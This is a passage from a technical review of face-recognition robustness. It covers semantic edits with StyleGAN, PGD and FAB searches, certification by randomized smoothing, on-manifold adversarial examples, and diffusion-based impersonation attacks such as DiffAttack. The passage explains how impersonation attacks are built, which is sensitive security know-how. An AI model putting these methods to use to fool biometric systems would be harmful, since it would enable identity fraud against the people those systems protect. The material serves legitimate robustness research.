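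One study removed faces turned to one side from the training data, trained networks on the rest, and then tested them on simulated faces. The networks did worse on faces turned to the missing side. If turned faces were just hard to render convincingly, scores should have fallen on both sides. The simulation therefore exposed a weakness that the networks had acquired from their training data. *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) had earlier combined deliberately biased training sets with a 3D face model to chart recognition scores over pose, lighting and expression.

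However, the control experiment gives similarity scores only for simulated faces, so it doesn't show that scores would drop as much for photographs of faces turned the same way. It also confirms that a known weakness appears in the simulator, whereas the search for adversarial regions requires inferring a weakness on photographs from an unexpected failure in the simulator.

In both photographs and simulations, face recognition generally gets worse as the head turns away from the camera. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) compared frontal photographs with pictures that other cameras took in the same recording, so that only the angle differed. Scores fell as the angle grew. Vertical angles had a much larger effect than horizontal ones, and views from below caused the most errors. At some angles, the software couldn't compute a template. *Analyzing the Impact of Shape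 & Context on the Face Recognition Performance* (2022) used rendered faces and found that verification dropped rapidly as the head turned. This agreement makes a region of failures at steep angles credible, but it provides little evidence about an unexpected pocket of failures elsewhere.

Synthetic test sets range from useful to misleading. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recognisers on 12 collections of synthetic faces and 7 of real photographs. The two best synthetic collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.90 with the real ones across four error measures. For ControlFace10k, the average was −0.46, so recognisers with lower error rates on photographs tended to have higher ones on the synthetic faces.

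Pose tests on generated faces can mislead, because the generator may change the person slightly along with the pose. ControlFace10k contains a frontal view and both profiles of each synthetic person. *SIG* (2024), which introduced the collection, found lower similarity across these views than among frontal images, and concluded that recognisers had room for improvement on pose. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe the collection's identities as poorly separated, so the low scores may be partly correct. Generated faces have no true identity, so *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected 555,000 human annotations for 48,000 image pairs. A 3D model avoids the problem by rendering the same head each time, but its images may look less like photographs.

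Rare errors are especially difficult to reproduce with synthetic faces. For Vec2Face, the correlation with real photographs was 0.98 when the threshold balanced false acceptances against false rejections, but 0.81 when the threshold was strict enough to exclude every stranger in the test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to an unnatural number of very similar pairs of different people in synthetic data. A search for rare failures could have a similar problem because it selects unusual images.

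The body-pose study is a more direct check because it goes from simulation back to photographs. Liu and colleagues retrained one program, PARE, partly on images from the failure regions. Its average joint error on photographs of ordinary activities fell from 81.8 to 77.5 millimetres. Retraining on random simulated poses lowered it to 79.8, so nearly half the improvement may have come from simulated data in general. On photographs of extreme poses, retraining with the failure regions lowered the error from 117.5 to 109.8 millimetres, while retraining with random poses lowered it only to 115.5. At least for extreme poses, the weaknesses found in simulation also affected accuracy on photographs.

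## How far can a face change before the recogniser loses its identity?

Image generators such as StyleGAN produce more convincing faces than a 3D face model, but editing a generated face can also change whose face it is. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the face realistic without changing its identity. They allowed only small edits to five attributes of a StyleGAN face, then searched those edits for one that made a recogniser match the face to another person.

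As in the 3D search, the generator was not trained to fool a recogniser, so its faces are unlikely to contain the kind of hidden alteration that GMAA adds.

### An ellipsoid around each face

StyleGAN converts a random code into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers and draws the face from w. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed how to find directions in the space of these intermediate codes that change one attribute. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for an attribute such as smiling. They then trained a linear classifier on examples drawn from the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers, which separates smiling from unsmiling codes with a flat boundary. The smile direction is at right angles to that boundary, and adding a little of it to w makes the face smile a little more.

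Pérez and colleagues took five such directions, v₁ to v₅, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. An edited face has the code

w′ = w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δ₅v₅

They gave each attribute a budget ε, the largest change that in their judgement still left the same person in the picture: 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. The size of a combined edit is then

‖δ‖ = √[(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)²]

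and the search may use any edit with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. These edits fill an ellipsoid around the original face, longest in the smile direction and narrowest in the gender direction.

An edit that uses half the pose budget (0.25) and half the smile budget (0.40) has size √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, which is within the limit of 1. Using both budgets in full gives 1.41, and using half of all five gives 1.12, so neither is allowed. An edit can use the full budget for one attribute only if it leaves the other four unchanged.

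### Searching inside the ellipsoid

The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which appeared earlier as an attack on pixels. Here it adjusts the five δ values. At each step it computes how a small change in each value would affect the recogniser's confidence in the right identity, working back through both the recogniser and StyleGAN, and moves in the direction that lowers this confidence. If the step ends outside the ellipsoid, PGD replaces the result with the nearest point inside. That point has the coordinates

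δᵢ / (1 + λ/εᵢ²)

where λ is whatever number brings the size of the edit to exactly 1. A simple numerical search finds it.

Suppose the edit is 0.25 for pose and 0.40 for smile, and the next step raises pose to 0.60. The edit's size is now 1.30. With λ at about 0.084, the projection pulls the edit back to roughly 0.45 for pose and 0.35 for smile. Dividing 0.60 and 0.40 by 1.30 would also bring the edit to the surface, at 0.46 and 0.31, but farther from where the step landed.

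Pérez and colleagues ran ten steps from each of ten random starting points. The method requires white-box access to the recogniser.

### How often the search succeeded

The test was a one-to-many search without a threshold. Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces, enrolled each as a different person, and attacked 5,000 of them. The recogniser failed on Anna if her edited face matched any other enrolled face more closely than it matched her original picture. "Robust accuracy" is the share of the 5,000 faces for which PGD found no such edit. The number of failures comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022). The last two columns give the robust accuracy when the limit on ‖δ‖ was 0.25 or 8 instead of 1.

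| Recogniser | Failures among 5,000 | Robust accuracy | Limit of ¼ | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 753 | 84.9% | 98.3% | 4.1% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 1,154 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 12.6% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 1,449 | 71.0% | 93.3% | 7.3% |

Very small edits, at a quarter of the limit, make the recogniser lose the identity of between 1.7% and 6.7% of faces. At eight times the limit it loses nearly all of them, but by then many of the pictures presumably show a different person, in which case the recogniser is right not to match them to the original.

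The set-up makes the recognisers look better in one respect than they would in practice. The gallery holds the same image that the search starts from, so an unedited face matches itself perfectly. A real system would have another photograph of Anna on file, in which the light, hair and background might differ, so her similarity score would start lower.

Robust accuracy also falls as the gallery grows. Pérez and colleagues give only round figures for the three recognisers together, from around 85% with 5,000 people to around 70% with a million. A gallery 200 times as large therefore roughly doubled the failure rate. Here a stranger has to score higher than Anna's own picture, and the best score among strangers rises only slowly as more are added. NIST's rule that false matches grow in proportion to the gallery applies instead to strangers who pass a fixed threshold.

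At a million faces, the generator may also be nearing the limit of how many different people it can produce. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated this limit by comparing the area covered by all of a generator's faces in embedding space with the area covered by one person's. For StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, the upper bound was 1.43 million people at a FAR of 0.1% and about 18,000 at a FAR of 1%. Randomly drawn faces don't spread out evenly, so some would be too close together well before their number reached the bound. Some of the wrong matches in the largest gallery could therefore be faces that a person would also mistake for Anna's.

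### Eyeglasses first, smiles near the end

To see which attributes the recognisers were sensitive to, Pérez and colleagues ranked the attributes by how much successful edits changed each one relative to its budget. Eyeglasses came first for all three recognisers, and smile and gender were in the last two places. Pose ranked above age for ArcFace and below it for the two FaceNets.

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* adds a more direct test, in which PGD could change only one attribute. The table gives the robust accuracy.

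| Recogniser | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Eyeglasses | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 84.9% |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 99.1% | 95.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 76.9% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 98.4% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 86.2% | 71.0% |

Changing the smile alone defeated ArcFace for about one face in a thousand, even though smile has the largest budget. This task is easier than impersonation, because a match with any of 99,999 other people counts as a failure by the recogniser. If changing only the smile so rarely makes ArcFace match Anna to someone else, it is very unlikely to make ArcFace match her to a chosen stranger. This fits the poor results of blended attribute lists in SemanticAdv. It also strengthens the case that GMAA's matches come mostly from the alteration its generator adds, and hardly at all from the expression.

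ArcFace failed on 15.1% of faces when the search could mix attributes, but its failures on single attributes add up to at most 6.2%. More than half of the failures therefore required changing several attributes together, and a tester who varied one attribute at a time would have missed them.

The order of the attributes depends on the budgets, so it isn't a fixed property of the recognisers. Gender comes last for ArcFace partly because a budget of 0.2 hardly lets it change. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, pose and expression affected recognisers more than age and lighting did, which puts expression near the top. Expressions in that study ranged from a frown to a broad smile. The two findings are compatible if these changes were larger than the smile budget allows, but nobody has measured both on a common scale.

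The directions aren't perfectly separate either. Shen and colleagues found that age and eyeglasses remained entangled in StyleGAN, so making a face older may also put glasses on it. Glasses could therefore have caused some of the failures in the age column.

### The distance to the nearest failure

PGD looks for any failure within a fixed limit. Pérez and colleagues also used the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which has no limit and looks for the smallest edit that makes the recogniser fail. FAB found a failure for all 5,000 faces. The average edit size was 3.17 for ArcFace, 2.68 for the CASIA-WebFace version of FaceNet and 2.44 for the VGGFace2 version.

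Those averages are only upper bounds on how far a face can change before the recogniser loses its identity, and probably loose ones. For ArcFace, 3 of FAB's 5,000 edits fell within the limit of 1, while PGD found failures within that limit for 753 faces. So for at least 750 faces, PGD found a nearer failure than the one FAB returned. For the two FaceNets, the counts were 10 for FAB against 1,154 for PGD, and 13 against 1,449.

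Other results in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* also suggest that FAB does not find the smallest edits. On ArcFace, its average edit size fell from 22.1 with one starting point and one candidate for the wrong identity to 2.6 with twenty of each, and there is no sign that it would stop falling if more were used. When FAB could change only pose, the average was 3.4, so being able to change four more attributes barely helped. FAB also changed gender more than any other attribute, although changing gender alone required by far the largest edits, at 28.9. A search that minimised edit size would probably have avoided changing gender. The paper acknowledges that FAB's steps are probably sub-optimal, but still treats FAB's ranking of attributes as a sign of which ones the recognisers rely on. That interpretation requires the edits to be close to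 the smallest possible.

FAB's results give a rough idea of how large the visible changes have to be. Fooling ArcFace with the smile alone took an average of 4.3 times the smile budget and produced mouths that were extremely open or tightly shut. With ten starting points but only one target identity, edits to all five attributes averaged 5.6. Making Anna match one particular person through ordinary edits may require changes far outside the region meant to preserve her identity, though a better search could well reduce that figure.

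Any failure PGD finds is real, but it can miss failures that exist in the ellipsoid. ArcFace's robust accuracy was 99.2% with one step from one starting point, 84.5% with ten steps and ten starting points in a repeat of the main setting, and 83.0% with twenty of each. The true figure is therefore lower than 84.9%, perhaps by only a few points, since quadrupling the search effort lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

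With only five attributes, a tester could nearly settle the question by brute force, since ten settings for each attribute make 100,000 faces. Testing them all would also show whether the failures around one face form a connected region, which Pérez and colleagues did not examine.

### What a certificate can establish

No attack can prove that a face has no failures nearby. Certification methods try to, and Pérez and colleagues used one called randomized smoothing. Other researchers had already proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a stronger guarantee for it. Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winner gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up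 a share p_B, the result of the vote provably stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the most likely identity if that identity has a large lead.

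In the face test, the noise goes into the five δ values, so each noisy copy is a randomly edited Anna. Suppose 90% of the copies match Anna and 10% match Clara, with σ at 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

This radius refers to the length of the edit, √(δ₁² + … + δ₅²), without taking the budgets into account. The radius includes a full change of pose, which has length 0.5, but the certificate doesn't cover a full change of smile, because its length of 0.8 is outside the radius.

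Pérez and colleagues certified 500 faces, using 10,000 noisy copies of each to estimate the share that the recogniser matched to the most common identity. The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, 0.58 for the CASIA-WebFace version of FaceNet and 0.53 for the other FaceNet version. Few faces had certificates that covered the identity-preserving region, so the paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool the recognisers.

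Cohen and colleagues point out that conservative methods may fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists, so a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack is possible. They prove that the vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius, but they do so by constructing a worst-case classifier with the same shares, and ArcFace may not behave like that classifier. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so even a large certified radius wouldn't rule out attacks on ArcFace used without voting.

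The noise can also change a face too much. With σ at 0.5, a typical noisy copy changes gender by two and a half times its budget. Pérez and colleagues also tried noise shaped to fit the ellipsoid, with a smaller spread for attributes with smaller budgets. At the lowest noise level they tried, about 55% of the copies would still fall outside the ellipsoid. To certify the whole ellipsoid at that level, the recogniser would have to match about 97.7% of the copies to Anna, assuming that all the rest could be matched to one other person. More than half of the copies matched to Anna would then lie outside the ellipsoid, the limit meant to preserve her identity. If some of those copies really do look like somebody else, a recogniser could miss the certificate by correctly not matching them to her.

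Stronger attacks very probably exist, since running PGD with more steps and starting points exposed more failures.

### Does the edited face still show the same person?

All these failure rates depend on the assumption that Anna is still recognisable after an edit of size 1 or less. Pérez and colleagues set the budgets by looking through StyleGAN's output and choosing values at which the faces "arguably" kept their identity. They report no ratings by independent viewers. The sum-of-squares rule for combining attributes is also an assumption, since a face made slightly older, turned slightly and given glasses may be harder to recognise than the rule predicts.

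Applying the same budgets to every face causes visible problems, because a step along the age direction that changes an adult's face only slightly quickly changes many of a child's features. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* notes that some of PGD's apparent successes were failures of the method, often with children's faces or images that already had flaws from the generator. Among FAB's results, some faces with large edits still closely resembled the original while others with small edits didn't, so ‖δ‖ is an imperfect measure of how much a person has changed.

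Identity may not have its own direction in latent space that an editor could hold fixed while changing the rest of the face. *Contrastive Learning for Diverse Disentangled Foreground Generation* (2022) looked for such a direction in StyleGAN, using codes for photographs of known people. Moving along the direction it found changed the person somewhat, but also opened the eyes wider and made the make-up heavier. This is weak evidence, because the published example covers only three faces.

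The closest human test comes from *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, which paired 12,000 synthetic faces with edited versions of themselves and asked nine people about each pair, on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The edits changed pose by up to 30 degrees, or changed lighting, age or expression. Most pairs still looked like one person to the viewers, but a significant number did not. Viewers also disagreed with one another. The median standard deviation of the answers for a pair was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than the gap between neighbouring answers if the five are evenly spaced.

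This supports the idea that moderate edits preserve identity, but it can't validate the budgets, because the faces came from a different generator, each edit changed a single attribute, and none added or removed glasses. Glasses account for the most failures, and Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that people also often fail to recognise someone who has just started or stopped wearing them.

A direct check would take little effort. Viewers could look at each of ArcFace's 753 failures beside the original face and the face ArcFace matched it to, and say which of the two it shows. Shankar and colleagues had to discard about a fifth of their pairs of video frames after a similar inspection. If viewers rejected the same share of these failures, ArcFace's robust accuracy would rise only from 84.9% to about 88%. But if the rejections were concentrated among the edits that add or remove glasses, the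 ranking of attributes could change much more than the overall accuracy.

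## Why would failures be continuous?

A recogniser could fail along a whole sequence of faces for two reasons. It may have learned some ordinary variation badly, so that its judgements become unreliable as a face changes in that way. Ruiz and colleagues created such a weakness on purpose by excluding faces turned to one side from the training data. Or an attack may have found an alteration that keeps fooling the recogniser as the expression changes, which we can call a carried alteration.

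A weak region is a fault in how the recogniser handles faces, and more photographs of the right kind should fix it. A carried alteration would reveal very little about how the recogniser handles expressions, however many the sequence covered.

### Errors on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) drew a similar distinction for image classifiers. They compared ordinary adversarial examples, in which any pixel may change, with on-manifold ones, which they define as images the classifier gets wrong even though the true label is still the most probable.

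FONTS, a dataset built for the study, has an exactly known manifold because it consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), generative models approximated the true manifold. The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the on-manifold attack could change only the settings or latent codes that produce an image.

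For each ordinary adversarial image from FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the closest image on the manifold. It was nearly always the original letter, so the attack had left the manifold at almost a right angle. They explain this with the gradient. If a classifier has learned its task well, its loss ℒ is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image. For any direction v along the manifold, then,

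v · ∇ℒ ≈ 0

The gradient ∇ℒ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, therefore points off the manifold. Similarly, if a recogniser ignores smiles, the gradient has no component in the smile direction for an attack to use.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold errors are just the mistakes an imperfectly trained classifier makes on new data, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is largely separate.

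The evidence is weakest for faces. The CelebA classifiers sorted small images into men and women instead of comparing identities, and most of the on-manifold faces didn't look very realistic. On-manifold attacks still succeeded less often as the test error fell, but this doesn't show that more data would stop impersonation.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that on-manifold attacks are the more successful kind. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's classifiers on unaltered images, under an attack on pixels, and under an attack on latent codes. The adversarially trained networks learned from images altered by one of these attacks.

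| Images and training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on latent-code attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, trained on pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
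| ImageNet, trained on latent-code attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

After ordinary training, the latent-code attack did more damage than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. The two were practically equal on ImageNet, and the pixel attack was stronger on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it left 3.92% accuracy and the latent-code attack left 10.74%. The two attacks also have separate limits with no common scale.

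Xiao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both attacks the same pixel budget. Accuracy fell to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, and to 22% when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least. The classifier's loss was evidently not flat along the manifold, and directions close to the manifold can be at least as dangerous as those far from it, which we would not expect from the gradient argument.

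Training on latent-code attacks raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures but lowered it by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10, so fixing on-manifold errors doesn't always improve a classifier overall. In the table, each kind of training protected mainly against the attack it used, which supports treating the two kinds of error as separate problems.

### Is GMAA's family a displaced copy?

Li and colleagues call GMAA's family of faces a manifold, which means only that the family is smooth and has few dimensions. It could still lie off the semantic face manifold, on a separate smooth surface that runs alongside it a short distance away.

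Li and colleagues found that the expression had little effect on their attack's scores, and Pérez and colleagues found that changing the smile alone rarely defeated ArcFace. Both findings suggest that the match comes mostly from δ, the alteration that GMAA adds to a non-adversarial edit of the expression. If δ were the same for every AU vector μ, GMAA's family would be an exact copy of Ben's natural expressions, shifted by δ, and would be continuous because his natural expressions are.

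A recogniser's ability to ignore expression could lengthen such a sequence. Once an alteration has moved Ben's embedding towards Anna's, the embedding should stay there while he smiles. The score changes slowly with expression, so a given margin covers a wide range of faces. This assumes that the recogniser also ignores expression in altered faces, which its training doesn't guarantee.

However, the two findings come from different systems. Li and colleagues' figures are average scores from two commercial services, while the smile result comes from StyleGAN faces and one direction in latent space. A scowl or a wide-open mouth might matter more than a smile. The findings make a displaced family the more likely explanation for GMAA but don't prove it.

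### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it. It relies on the ordinary expression editor that Li and colleagues use to make state sets, here called G_exp. For one photograph x and n AU vectors, a researcher would subtract the unattacked faces from the attacked ones:

δ(μᵢ) = G(x, μᵢ) − G_exp(x, μᵢ)

The share of the difference that stays constant is then

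Q = |δ̄|² / average of |δ(μᵢ)|²

where δ̄ is the average of the n differences. Q is 1 if all the differences are identical. For 20 unrelated differences of equal size it is 0.05, and if they had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another, it would be 0.81.

Three precautions would be necessary:

- **Moving features.** An alteration at the corner of Ben's mouth moves when he smiles. The researcher should first warp every difference image to a common face shape, or Q will come out too low.
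- **Chance differences between generators.** Two generators trained separately may differ in colour or sharpness at every expression, which would raise Q. Training G_exp twice from different random starts would show how large this effect is.
- **Pixels instead of embeddings.** Ben's unattacked faces all have embeddings near his own, and his successful attacked faces all lean towards Anna's. The difference between the embeddings would therefore look fairly constant even if the alterations had nothing in common.

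To test whether the constant part of the alteration causes the match, a researcher could add the alteration from Ben's neutral face to his unattacked grin. If the result still matched Anna, the generator would be carrying one alteration across expressions. If only the alteration made for the grin produced a match, the generator would be computing a new one each time. Even that wouldn't point to a weak region unless some of the unattacked faces also moved appreciably towards Anna, so the results should include the scores of the G_exp faces too.

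A constant difference could also be natural, such as a slightly narrower nose. To check, the researcher could use Stutz and colleagues' method to find the closest face that a separate, non-adversarial generator can produce. If that face no longer matched Anna, the match probably depended on something off the manifold. The researcher would have to put ordinary photographs of Anna through the same procedure, since regenerating a face can change the score.

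### How much room there is for attacks

A smooth family of adversarial images may not require any special weakness. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many mutually perpendicular directions can be used to attack one image. Pushing an image along the gradient has the largest effect, and a push of the same size in another direction has a fraction α of that effect. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have that fraction, because the squares of the fractions can't add up to more than 1. If a fifth of the full effect is enough to fool the network, up to 25 perpendicular directions will fool it.

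On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions for one simple network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of them fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, they found 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred. These perturbations were large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 18% of the brightness range, and digits are much simpler than faces. Still, the adversarial images around one picture can fill a region with many dimensions.

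Such regions may also connect to the class they imitate. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of images that a network gave the same label and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. In one set of 1,000 pairs, the second image showed something different from the first and had been altered to get the same label. They found a path for every pair in this set and in two others of the same size, though they could check only sampled points along each path. For faces, the equivalent would be an unbroken path from Ben's altered photograph to a real photograph of Anna, with every image along it accepted as Anna.

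In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) extended this from paths to surfaces. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images that all had that label. At their chosen resolution, they filled all 6,000 loops across six classifiers, so they found no holes in the decision regions.

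The images along these paths and surfaces don't have to look natural, so the accepted images could form a connected region even if some images partway through Ben's smile were rejected. Connected regions in pixel space are apparently normal for classifiers, so finding one in a face recogniser wouldn't favour either explanation.

Another measurement by Fawzi and colleagues does support the idea that alterations carry over between images. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found 200 directions, shared by many images, in which the boundary between classes curves sharply and the networks are especially sensitive. For one network, the component of an adversarial perturbation in these directions had 0.64 times the length of the whole perturbation, compared with 0.25 for random noise and 0.10 for the difference between two natural images. Natural variation therefore lies mostly outside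 the sensitive directions that attacks use. Because different images share these directions, an alteration that works on one image should often work on another, especially when the images are as similar as two expressions of the same face.

### Regularity in embedding space

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, trace continuous failures to a different source, the embeddings themselves. Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere in d-dimensional space, where d is often 512. Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces sharing an attribute, such as being male, largely fill a smaller sphere within it that spans only k dimensions.

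Suppose Anna's embedding points in a random direction. Its squared length is spread evenly over the d dimensions on average, so k of them hold a share k/d. The closest point on the smaller sphere therefore has a typical cosine similarity to Anna of

√(k/d)

For k = 128 and d = 512, this is 0.5, well above both thresholds in the Anna and Ben example. The recogniser would then accept at least one male face as Anna.

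The closest point wouldn't be the only one the recogniser accepts. If p is that point, any other point y on the smaller sphere has a similarity to Anna of 0.5 × (p · y). At a threshold of 0.24, the recogniser accepts every y with p · y above 0.48, which means every y within about 61 degrees of p. At a threshold of 0.40, the limit is about 37 degrees. In both cases, the accepted points form one unbroken cap.

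This is compatible with a very low false acceptance rate. Cosines between random directions in 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.044, so a random stranger's embedding would almost never land in the cap. But someone who can choose an embedding freely can aim for it.

Kim and colleagues support the conjecture by mixing typical embeddings for an attribute and drawing faces from the mixtures with an inverse model, which turns an embedding into a face. The faces kept the attribute. The researchers treat this as confirmation, but the pictures are weaker evidence than that, because a model built to draw faces will tend to draw one from almost any embedding. The geometry concerns attributes such as gender and race. Varying Ben's expression should barely move his embedding, so it wouldn't move the embedding across the cap.

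The cap is closer to a weak region than to a carried alteration, because it consists of whole faces that the recogniser can't separate from Anna's. But it results from the threshold and the number of dimensions as much as from missing training data. By the formula, impersonation needs k to be at least dτ², where τ is the threshold, so a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues trained a prototype recogniser for a higher threshold and cut their attack's success by more than 80%. Raising the threshold of an existing recogniser, without retraining it, made it reject too many genuine users.

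### Predictions about transfer and training data

The two explanations predict different results in several tests.

| Test | Weak region | Carried alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the expression without attacking | Some expressions fail | Almost none fail |
| Try the sequence on another recogniser | It fails at similar expressions if its training had the same gaps | The sequence tends to succeed or fail as a whole |
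| Train on more varied ordinary photographs | Failures become much rarer | Little changes |
| Train on pixel attacks | Little changes | Failures become rarer |

The prediction about transfer is the least certain. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that recognition models agree more about natural images than about images off the manifold, so attacks that stay near it should transfer better. Their method improved transfer for ten existing attacks on image classifiers. But it often keeps images "near the manifold" just by resizing them or reducing their colour depth. GMAA and its rivals already use random resizing to improve transfer, and both kinds of change may help simply by removing fragile patterns.

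Carried alterations can also transfer between recognisers that share sensitive directions. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that alterations to images often carried over from one classifier to another, while alterations to a classifier's internal representations seemingly did not. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that embeddings from two face recognisers aren't interchangeable, but mixing the same faces in the same proportions usually gave matching people in both. So neither successful transfer alone nor the large differences in MAA's success rate between recognisers are enough to identify the cause.

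Retraining would better distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could train one recogniser on an ordinary collection, a second on the same collection plus many more expressions of each person, and a third on images altered by pixel attacks, then run a newly trained GMAA generator against all three. If Stutz and colleagues' results hold for faces, the extra expressions would hardly reduce the success of a carried alteration. Pixel-attack training should reduce it more, although GMAA's alterations have no size limit and could be larger than those the third recogniser learned to resist.

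## Do diffusion-based attacks produce continuous families too?

Many attacks published since GMAA use a diffusion model instead of a GAN, and their reported success rates are much higher. A diffusion model can generate smooth sequences of faces, so it could in principle produce a continuous adversarial family. But two of the most recent attacks, DiffAttack and Adv-TGD, were scored on one image for each pair of faces, so their results don't show whether recognisers also fail on similar faces.

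### Steering a frozen model

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) build *DiffAttack* on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model they had used a month earlier in *Adv-TGD*. The model's encoder compresses a photograph into a latent code, a grid of numbers with an eighth of the photograph's height and width. A decoder turns the code back into a picture, and a network called a U-Net removes noise from codes. The attack keeps all three frozen, never changing their weights.

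The attack trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the layers where a text prompt normally influences the picture. To build it, Ahmadieh and Karimian use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + c·BA

where c is a fixed scale. In both attacks, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the adapter would need 32,000 new numbers instead of a million.

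One round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder turns Ben's photograph into a code z, and the attack mixes in random noise ε. The result is √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε, where a sets how much of the original remains.
2. The U-Net, with its adapter, estimates the noise as ε̂. Removing this estimate gives a cleaned code ẑ.
3. The decoder turns ẑ into a face, and the surrogate recognisers compare it with Anna's photograph.
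4. The attack works back through the frozen networks to find how each adapter weight affected the result, and adjusts those weights slightly.

Combining the first two steps gives

ẑ = z + √((1 − a)/a) · (ε − ε̂)

so a perfect estimate of the noise would return Ben's own code. The adapter changes his face by introducing errors into the estimate. (Some diffusion models predict a mixture of noise and image, which changes the factor but not the principle.)

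Both attacks use three identity losses. One raises the similarity to Anna until it reaches each surrogate's threshold, one moves the embedding in the direction from Ben's embedding to Anna's, and one lowers the similarity to Ben. These losses use one photograph of each person, and the adapter learns a change for that pair alone. Each new pair therefore needs a new adapter, trained for 45 rounds in DiffAttack and 65 in Adv-TGD.

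Adv-TGD also penalises errors in the noise estimate, which keeps the result close to Ben's photograph, and uses a mask to confine the edit to his face. DiffAttack edits the whole image, and its printed loss has no term for appearance. Apparently only the starting code, the small adapter and the short training keep its output close to the original.

Other attacks steer the model without an adapter. DiffAIM, the method in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, uses gradients to guide denoising towards the target's identity and a separate term to preserve the structure of the face. Adv-Diffusion alters the latent code. *DiffProtect* (2023), an early attack of this kind, used a pretrained diffusion autoencoder. It presented diffusion models as an alternative to GAN-based methods, most of which had to be trained for one fixed target.

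### Reported success rates

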